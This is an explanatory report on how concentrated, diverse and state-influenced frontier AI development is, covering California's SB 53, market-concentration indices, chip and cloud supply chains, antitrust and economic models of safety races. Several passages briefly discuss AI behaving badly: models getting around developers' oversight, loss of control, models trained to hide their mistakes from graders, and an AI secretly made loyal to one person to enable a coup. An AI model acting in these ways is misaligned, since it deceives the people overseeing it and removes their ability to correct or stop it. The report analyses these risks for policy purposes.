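# Concentration, diversity and state influence over frontier AI developers

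## What do concentration, diversity and state influence mean for AI developers?

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are American and Chinese companies. There are few frontier developers, largely because training such models takes enormous amounts of computing power and money, and their small number raises questions about safety and power. Concentration is the degree to which a few organisations hold most of some quantity, such as users, computing power or capability. Diversity is the degree to which developers' models differ. State influence is any means by which a government changes what a developer builds, releases or refuses. Proposals for organising the industry range from a single government-led project to many competing developers, and their proponents often disagree about which danger is most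 important to avoid.

### From training to release

To train a frontier model, a developer uses thousands of chips to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until it predicts a huge body of text and other data well. Further training shapes its behaviour and builds skills such as programming. Before releasing the model, the developer can use it internally to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. The company can then sell access to the public while keeping the weights on its own servers, give the model only to selected customers or partners (restricted release), or publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify (open weights).

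Comparing the products on sale may miss the largest gaps in capability, because a developer that uses its best model internally to speed up work on the next one could pull well ahead of its rivals without releasing anything. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own development work, and similar though less alarming evidence from OpenAI.

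California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use does not count as deployment. But the largest developers must explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify.

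The Act also defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), counting later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Legislators raised that figure from $100 million to answer opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Computing power is only a proxy, because a developer with better methods could reach the frontier with less of it. The Act requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027.

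Executives of six of the main American AI companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Nvidia differs from the other five because it mainly supplies the chips on which others train their models. The heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *AI in 2026* (Shivam, 2026) notes that Microsoft is nonetheless investing in its own models and that Amazon has released one with open weights. El Badil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026), a November comparison of leading models, includes the Chinese developer DeepSeek alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

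There are many more models than developers, so the market looks more crowded to customers than it is. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together launched 44 major models in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them within six weeks, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026).

### Number, independence and diversity

The number of AI developers can grow without leading to more separate decisions or more kinds of AI, although people who call for "more developers" often assume that more companies would bring both.

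Suppose five companies each train a frontier model. They have different names, staff and customers, but all five rent their computers from one cloud provider. One investment fund owns a large stake in each company and appoints directors to every board. All five also use the same training method, which rewards a model whenever human graders approve of its answer.

There are five developers, but they are much less independent than one would expect from that number. Independence is a developer's ability to decide and act without the consent of a rival, supplier, investor or government. If the cloud provider they share objects to a certain kind of release, it can stop all five companies, and a government that wants to stop them needs to persuade only the provider. If the fund that invests in them wants faster growth, all five boards face the same demand. Diversity is also low. Graders sometimes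 approve confident wrong answers, so all five models learn to hide their mistakes in similar ways. If a company asks a rival's model to check its own, the rival's model may make the same mistake.

The number of developers, their independence and the diversity of their models can change separately. If one company builds its own data centres and buys out the fund, it becomes more independent, but there are still five developers and its model still has the shared flaw. If another company invents a new training method, diversity increases, but the cloud provider can still cut off that company's computing power. If two of the companies then merge and keep developing both of their models, the number of developers falls to four but the range of models stays the same.

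The number also doesn't measure concentration. If one of the five held nine-tenths of the computing power, the other four might do little to restrain it.

AI companies depend on one another to varying degrees. In January 2026 Apple announced that its future models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology, which makes it reliant on Google for this part of its work. But Shivam also described Microsoft, Google and Meta developing their own chips to depend less on outside suppliers. Google now offers its chips to others too, and reported nearly 100 customers for them in November. A developer that can choose between two chip suppliers can more easily refuse either one, even if it still needs one of them.

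In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether a world with many AI systems would be safer because each could hold the others in check. He warned that if the systems were copies or slight modifications of one template, they might all contain the same flaw. He added that open publication could increase the number of developers while making their systems more alike, because more of them would work from the same code. He left open which effect would be larger.

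### Direct and indirect state influence

A government is one of the parties whose consent a developer may need, and it can influence the developer directly or indirectly. Direct influence relies on a formal power over the decision, such as the power to issue an order, vote the government's shares in a company it partly owns, or withhold a licence the developer needs. Indirect influence leaves the developer legally free to refuse but makes refusal risky, for example because it could lose a contract or subsidy. This includes informal pressure, such as a private call from an official who hints at tougher regulation. Indirect influence is harder to challenge, even where it is just as effective, because a phone call may leave no record, while an order normally leaves a document that a court or legislature can examine.

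The American review of new models in 2026 was on the border between direct and indirect state influence. In July, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the government was close to completing a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before their public release. It was unclear which models the scheme would cover and whether it was voluntary in practice. The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. By October, Conner (2026) was describing the arrangement in *The Many Open Questions* as a "de facto" licensing system. The scheme was formally voluntary, which made its influence indirect, but if Conner's description is right, developers had reason to treat it as direct.

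Congress may settle the matter. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make government approval a condition of releasing an advanced model, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, regard as in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. The September accord has hardened in a similar way. Its single page, which no court can enforce, asks companies to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. By 4 December, as Hashim and colleagues reported, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump has told agencies to use in place of AI.)

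AI developers probably have closer ties to the state when there are fewer of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if western countries merged their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. Government officials, including the US president, have limited attention, so they can work more closely with each project when there are fewer projects. This makes each project and the government less independent of each other.

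### Loss of control, misuse and the seizure of power

Any arrangement of the AI industry has to guard against three harms. The first is loss of control, where an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. The second is misuse by outsiders, where people who neither run the developer nor govern the country use the developer's AI, possibly after stealing it, to do serious damage, for example by building a biological weapon. The third is seizure or abuse of power by insiders or the state, where people with authority over the AI use it against everyone else. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power, using AI to replace the human cooperation it would otherwise need. An elected government that used AI to spy on its opponents would be abusing power without a coup.

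Bostrom distinguished the "control problem" of how to design AI that does what its designers intend from the "political problem" of how to ensure that those whom AI empowers use it for the common good. Misuse and the seizure of power both belong to the political problem, but it helps to treat them separately because their obvious remedies conflict. Restricting access to a model keeps it from terrorists, but also leaves those who control access in sole possession of it.

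California's Act covers only part of this. In AGORA's copy, the Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A takeover of public institutions that caused no deaths, injuries or property damage might also fall outside it.

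Changing the number of developers seldom moves all three harms in the same direction. Suppose several rivals merge into one company and, as Bostrom supposed, making a finished AI safe takes six months of extra work. In a close race, a developer that stops to do this work may lose its lead to someone less careful. A developer without close rivals has time for it, so the merger lowers the risk of losing control. But the merger also raises the risk of a seizure of power. It removes the competitors best placed to expose wrongdoing, and Forethought argues that if an insider had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to one person, fewer independent experts would be in a position to find out and no rival would have AI of similar power.

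The same merger might reduce misuse, because thieves would have fewer security systems to try. Forethought is cautious about this gain, since a single project would be a more tempting target. The merger could also make loss of control more likely. Competing companies have a motive to examine each other's products and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and without that scrutiny a dangerous flaw could go unnoticed.

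Adding developers makes it less likely that one small group will monopolise advanced AI, but it can increase the risk of misuse. Bostrom imagines a case in which AI makes it cheap to engineer a destructive microbe while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. Each additional group with access to the technology is then another that might release the microbe, whether by accident, for blackmail or in war. These arguments only give the direction of the effects. Neither Bostrom nor Forethought reliably estimates their size, which is what a government choosing between one project and five would most need to know.

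### Unipolar and multipolar outcomes

Much of this debate uses two terms from international relations. A "unipolar" world has one centre of power, and a "multipolar" world has more than two, or sometimes more than one (EA Forum, 2021). In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) set out an early version of the unipolar case, arguing that a single decision-making agency at the highest level could end arms races, but that if it went bad, a whole civilisation would go bad with it. *Superintelligence 17*, which summarises his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes the opposite as a multipolar scenario, in which no single agent takes over the world.

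The words "unipolar" and "multipolar" describe outcomes. Five developers today could still lead to a unipolar outcome if one pulled far enough ahead, and a single developer could build many AI systems. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply the words to the AIs themselves and consider how many superintelligent systems will shape the future. They suppose that each system has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If there is only one system, humanity's chance is one in ten. If there are many, about a tenth should be on humanity's side, which might be enough to protect it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that multipolar outcomes are safer, unless the AIs fall into lasting conflict and people die in the crossfire. But this reasoning works only if the systems differ. If a thousand AIs had the same design and the same flaw, either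 all or none of them would share humanity's values, and humanity's chance would still be one in ten.

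## How many independent frontier developers are there?

The number of frontier developers ranges from about twenty to fewer than five, depending on whether one measures model releases, customer use or computing power. Even five may be too many to call independent, because some rent their computers from a rival that also invests in them.

### Counting equal firms

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of a market. If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the HHI is 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, in this case 3.3. This is lower than four because squaring gives large firms more weight. If the two smallest firms merged, the index would rise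 to 3,400, equivalent to 2.9 equal firms. American competition agencies treat a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated, a threshold equivalent to about 5.6 equal firms.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the index for successive stages of the AI supply chain, from the models people use back to the machines that make the chips.

| What the index covers | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
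|---|---|---|
| Organisations producing frontier models, 2025 | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of models on one platform, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging that joins the memory and the processor into a working chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

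Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. The chip figures support half of that conclusion well, but the two figures for models are much weaker evidence.

### Testing the figures for models

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. It excludes people's use of ChatGPT and other developers' own apps, and OpenAI alone has around a billion users. OpenRouter also makes switching between models easy, so its customers probably spread their requests more widely than most people do. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, but their share of all AI use is unlikely to be that high. Akimitsu acknowledges that the platform's data are not a census.

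The figure for producers has a different problem. It is based on 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, few of which can have been close to the best available. Each release counts once, so a company with five modest models counts five times as much as a company with one leading model. The result, equivalent to twenty equal firms, better describes the spread of activity in large AI models than the number of frontier developers.

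The same kind of list looks very concentrated when the models are grouped by country. Akimitsu's index rose from about 2,977 in 2023, equivalent to 3.4 countries with equal shares, to about 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to 1.8. The 2026 figure is provisional because it covers only 23 models released by July. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which implies an index slightly above 4,000, or 2.5 equal countries. The rise may be less steep than it looks, but the American and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over the makers of about nine in ten of the 2025 models.

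Computing power better indicates who can compete at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Its central estimates, in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents, are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX). If these five were the whole market, their shares would give an HHI of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 equal-sized firms.

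That calculation leaves out Chinese developers and whatever Microsoft and Amazon use for their own models, so the number of equal firms is probably somewhat higher. The estimates are also uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 million, well behind OpenAI, to 2.5 million, well ahead. The estimates are only a rough guide to training because they also include research and running models for customers. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers.

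A newcomer might be able to rent computing power that these five do not use, but this spare capacity could shrink quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had 15 to 20 per cent, were growing faster than the total supply. As an illustration, if their combined share started at 20 per cent and grew by a third each year, it would reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent within five. This assumes that both companies can keep paying for such growth.

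### Who owns the computers

Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone held roughly a quarter, mostly in chips of its own design.

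Google is therefore a competitor, supplier and investor to Anthropic. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic, but in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second one. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. If Google or SpaceX declined to renew a contract, Anthropic would have to replace the lost computing power, which is already scarce.

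Anthropic has reduced this danger by also renting from Amazon and CoreWeave. OpenAI, which once relied mainly on Microsoft, signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. But these suppliers depend on the same companies further up the supply chain. A developer can rent Google's chips to avoid relying on Nvidia's, but TSMC packages most advanced AI chips, whoever designed them.

At such a point, a halt in supply is usually a much greater danger than a higher price. Akimitsu explains this with the standard result that if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. If a metal accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 10 per cent rise in the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.01 per cent, but the chip cannot be made without the metal. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary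 gallium, which some chips need, and banned its export to the United States in 2024. Concentration this far up the supply chain therefore lets states, as well as companies, hurt developers they have no authority over.

### Investors and partners

Counting partners as one firm or two can change the HHI a great deal. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reproduces estimates of each firm's share of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023. OpenAI had 39 per cent, Microsoft 30 per cent and Google 7 per cent, but Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models. These three shares alone give an HHI of 2,470, equivalent to about four equal firms, if OpenAI and Microsoft are counted separately, and 4,810, equivalent to about two, if they are counted as one. The market has changed a lot since then, but the same choice affects any count made today.

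The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal power to demand internal documents about three such partnerships. Its report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), covers Microsoft's investment of $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon's $8 billion in Anthropic and Google's $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Each partnership gave the cloud company a large financial interest in the developer and required the developer to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services. The investor therefore got part of its money back as revenue, and the developer had to remain its customer for a time.

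Cloud companies' influence over developers' decisions varied more. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic were non-voting, according to press reports cited by the FTC. But at least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a right to consult with or advise the developer, and some included exclusive or preferential treatment. Cloud companies also learned about their partners' finances, models and future plans. One cloud company described this as a ["multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure"](the FTC's summary).

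The FTC's staff did not judge whether any of this was illegal, and their documents ended in September 2024. Some ties have since loosened, and others have formed. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from April 2026 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI is no longer exclusive, although Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's technology until 2032. In February 2026, Nvidia was reportedly close to investing about $20 billion in OpenAI, which buys its chips.

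Cen and colleagues used a language model to extract 37,472 relationships among 4,520 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most. An algorithm that groups organisations by their connections put OpenAI with Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic with Amazon, Salesforce and Palantir. This suggests that developers belong to loose blocs with their suppliers and customers.

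The map gives mixed evidence on whether the network is becoming more concentrated. The best-connected tenth of organisations held a growing share of ties after 2023, even as more organisations appeared. But the equivalent number of equally connected organisations also rose, which points to less concentration. Cen and colleagues count relationships, so a minor software licence can carry as much weight as a $10 billion investment. Their search also began from 36 model providers and used English-language sources, which makes those providers look more central.

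### Why the number might shrink

Training a model is expensive but each further use of it is cheap, which Korinek and Vipra argue favours large companies. If a model costs $1 billion to train, a developer with 100 million customers needs $10 from each to recover the cost, while one with 10 million needs $100. The $1 billion figure is realistic. The FTC quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to that much. One model can also write code, plan holidays and check documents, so a company that has paid to train it can enter many markets at little extra cost.

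Data and talent add to the advantage. Owners of search engines and social networks have text and images that others cannot obtain, and many websites now block the programs that collect training data. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that 79 per cent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's program. A newcomer may therefore be unable to gather what older companies collected freely. Researchers prefer employers with enough computing power for ambitious work, so the companies with the most chips also find it easier to hire.

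User feedback could make a developer's lead self-reinforcing. A popular model produces more records of what people ask for and which answers they accept. Its developer can train on these records, and the improved model attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates this loop at different strengths to find the point at which a market of several firms tips into a monopoly. The simulation shows that tipping is possible under its assumptions, but it does not measure how strong the loop is in practice.

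### Why it might not

So far, no single developer has come to dominate the market. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard, where users compare two answers and choose the better one. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Users would prefer the leading model's answer to the second-placed model's only about 55 per cent of the time, which gave customers little reason to stay with either company if the other was cheaper.

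Better methods help newcomers catch up by reducing the compute needed to match older models. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take about 3 × 10^24 two years later. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times, based only on the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

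In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the figures. California's Act uses the same number to define a frontier developer, so a company could in principle reach the frontier without the Act applying to it.

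Computing power still matters. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods. Most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI. A company that discovers a better method can also keep it secret, or use it with ten times as many chips as a newcomer has. Falling costs probably help developers that are some months behind, including those that publish open weights, more than anyone trying to take the lead.

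### What antitrust law can reach

Competition authorities can review a merger between two developers, or a cloud company's purchase of a stake in one, but companies have found ways to get much of the benefit of a merger without formally merging. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Inflection still existed, but it had lost most of the people who could compete with Microsoft. The deal attracted the attention of antitrust authorities as a possible takeover in disguise. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and describe similar ones between Amazon and Adept, and between Google DeepMind and Character.ai.

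Competition authorities have much less power over the chip supply chain, where concentration is highest. As Akimitsu points out, a merger review cannot create a second maker of lithography machines or force a foreign state to open its refineries. Governments try to change these markets with export controls and subsidies instead. A high HHI is also not enough to show that a company has done anything wrong, because the company may have won its customers with a better product.

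Competition policymakers also have to decide how much concentration is acceptable, which depends on more than their usual concern with prices. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that a government could lose power over an AI provider that became too big to fail. It adds that a more decentralised market would make it harder to control access to powerful AI and to coordinate on safety. CNAS wants American policymakers to define acceptable levels of concentration at each stage of the supply chain.

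Merger review does not apply when a developer pulls ahead through its own research, and an index of market shares would not show the lead if the company kept its best model for internal use.

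## Does adding developers make the race more dangerous?

Economists have built several models of what happens to safety as the number of competing AI developers grows. In all of them, racing means developing faster, or with less safety work, for fear that a rival will get ahead. In most, developers race harder as more rivals join. In others, adding a second developer creates most of the danger, and further rivals make everyone more careful. The models differ in who is harmed when one developer skimps on safety and in how much a developer gains by finishing first.

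### Cutting safety to get ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

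The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point on a ten-point scale, which is seldom enough to overtake a more skilful rival. If µ is 0.5, dropping precautions can outweigh any difference in skill.

The teams also feel some enmity, e, towards one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

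Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that one team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance when seε/µ = ε/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety (s = 1) if µ/(en) exceeds 1. Every team choosing this safety level is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing its own choice alone.

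Adding teams therefore reduces safety, because a team with nine rivals will probably lose anyway and so has less to lose by cutting corners than a team with one rival. If e is 1 and µ is 2, two teams take full precautions, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With the same e and µ, the formulas for two teams give a 33 per cent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everyone's. When capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, but it takes only as much care over safety as its lead allows. Extra teams make a narrow lead more likely. In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If e and µ are both low, though, making capabilities public can be safer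 than each team knowing only its own.

Adding teams reduces the danger in only one case, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. Only teams with low capability take risks in this case, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues considered this a special case and generally favoured encouraging teams to merge.

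### Why two might be the worst number

In that model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team that expects to lose has little to fear from its own carelessness. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) instead assumes that any developer can destroy all of them. Each developer decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a developer more competitive, but if any developer loosens them past an unknown threshold, everyone dies.

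A developer that is stricter than its loosest rival can loosen up to that rival's level without adding to the danger, so all of them end up equally loose. How loose they are depends on the developer that most wants to win. In Polborn's worked example, where risk rises steadily as restrictions loosen, the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + [N²/(N − 1)] × [(1 + π/N)/(απ)]).

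N is the number of developers, π is the value of winning compared with the loss from catastrophe, and α measures how decisively strength determines the winner. If π is 0.1 and α is 3, the chance for two developers is 1/(1 + 4 × 3.5), or 6.7 per cent. The chance falls to 6.1 per cent for three developers and 4.5 per cent for five. If strength is much more decisive, with α at 30, the chance is 42 per cent for two developers and 32 per cent for five.

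Adding further rivals makes the race safer because slightly loosening safety precautions is less likely to win a developer the prize when it has many competitors. A catastrophe, meanwhile, would be almost as bad for each developer as before ("Dead is dead", as Polborn puts it). A single developer would be safer still, because it would have no rivals to beat.

This result holds only if the prize is worth no more than survival and the developers settle on the safest equilibrium, although complete recklessness by everyone is always also an equilibrium. It also depends on there being a single threshold that is the same for all developers. A fifth developer therefore doesn't add a fifth chance of some new mistake, as it might if the developers used different methods or had different security standards.

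### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

A year later, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presented a model in which more firms do make the race riskier. It assumes that the industry has a fixed pool of resources, such as computing power and skilled staff, and that each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but every firm shares that benefit.

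Suppose the industry has 100 units of computing power. A single firm might spend 40 on speed and 60 on safety, because it has no competitors. If five firms split the same 100 units equally, each might spend 15 of its 20 units on speed to stay ahead of the others. The industry would then spend 75 units on speed and only 25 on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Below that size, a firm expects to gain from achieving it. Suppose that winning without a catastrophe is worth 10, every firm loses 30 in a catastrophe, and AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one whoever builds it. The winner expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, and a firm that loses the race expects −12. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will, each would rather be the winner.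 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "cancellation effect", in which a higher risk of catastrophe does not stop the race.

The critical size also matters for policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but in a market with few firms it can also make AGI safer, because some of the extra resources go to safety, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work (2026). Dziuda suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. In the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that slows everyone lets each of them spend more on safety without falling behind.

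### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how fast developers would race under a similar conflict of interests. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers, with the safety share fixed at 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's future profits.

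Faster research ends the period sooner but leaves less time to learn about safety. Hazard is the rate at which catastrophe occurs, and a total hazard of 0.12 means a probability of catastrophe of about 11 per cent. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces total hazard. A developer accepts the delay only if V reaches a minimum, which Gan calls the developer's hurdle. A developer with a higher hurdle works faster.

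The hurdle depends on five quantities:

- N is the number of developers.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a developer values a profit that comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent.
- Π is the commercial prize that the winner takes.
- B is the value that each developer keeps if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. Gan sets Π at three times B.
- κ measures how much an early finish helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Gan's value is 0.075, so a lead of one year multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

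Suppose the developers are level and one considers finishing slightly earlier. Per month saved, there are three effects on its expected payoff, each measured as a proportion of that payoff:

1. The industry's hazard rises. Each developer accounts for one Nth of the total hazard, so its own speeding up costs V/N.
2. Profits come sooner, which is worth r.
3. Its chance of the prize rises from 1/N at a rate of κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). Multiplying this by Π and dividing by the developer's expected payoff, Π/N + B, gives κ(N − 1)Π/[N(Π + NB)].

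The developer stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains. Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

For two developers this is 0.5 + 7.5 × 3/5 = 5.0 per cent a month. For three it is 0.75 + 7.5 × 2 × 3/6, or 8.3 per cent, and for four it is 1.0 + 7.5 × 3 × 3/7, or 10.6 per cent.

A common rule binds every developer at once, through either a limit on speed or a safety duty. In Gan's version, all developers have the same research share, set to maximise their joint profits. That share reflects the whole hazard, and because all developers finish together, speed doesn't improve anyone's chance of winning the prize. The hurdle falls to r, or 0.25 per cent.

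| Developers | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power for research (%) | Length of the period (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three, racing | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four, racing | 10.6 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The 75 per cent is an assumption in the scenario, not an estimate of the real danger. Gan took it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The other probabilities follow from those choices. When Gan started from 25 per cent instead, the common rule reduced the probability to 3.8 per cent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 per cent. If the full-speed probability is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ produces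 the assumed pace, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would make developers exceed it.

Gan also assumes that delay is useful because it allows time for safety research. In the main scenario, a year of this research reduces the hazard at every later stage by about 64 per cent. If the research did not reduce the hazard, going slower would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule would not slow developers down.

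Gan's model assumes at least two developers, but setting N to 1 in the formula removes the contest and leaves a hurdle of r. A monopolist would then go as slowly as three developers under a common rule, with the same 6 per cent chance of catastrophe, because it has no rival to beat and can't pass part of the hazard on to other developers. This result strongly favours monopoly, but only on the risk of losing control of AI, the only catastrophe in the model.

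### If every developer brings its own danger

Gan's main version assumes that the number of developers doesn't affect the industry's total hazard at a given pace. This isolates the effect of incentives, but it is unrealistic if each new developer is another place where something can go wrong.

In a second version, each developer adds a fixed hazard equal to a third of the three-developer total. The hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB), which is 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so each developer races hardest when there are three. The probability of catastrophe still rises with each developer added, from one to five, because each is another source of danger.

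Polborn's result probably depends on leaving out this effect. A fourth or fifth rival may make each developer more cautious, but the industry becomes safer only if the extra caution outweighs the extra chances of an accident.

### One developer's restraint

If one of Gan's three developers adopted the common rule's pace alone, the other two would cut research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. This drop is only 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would bring if it bound all three.

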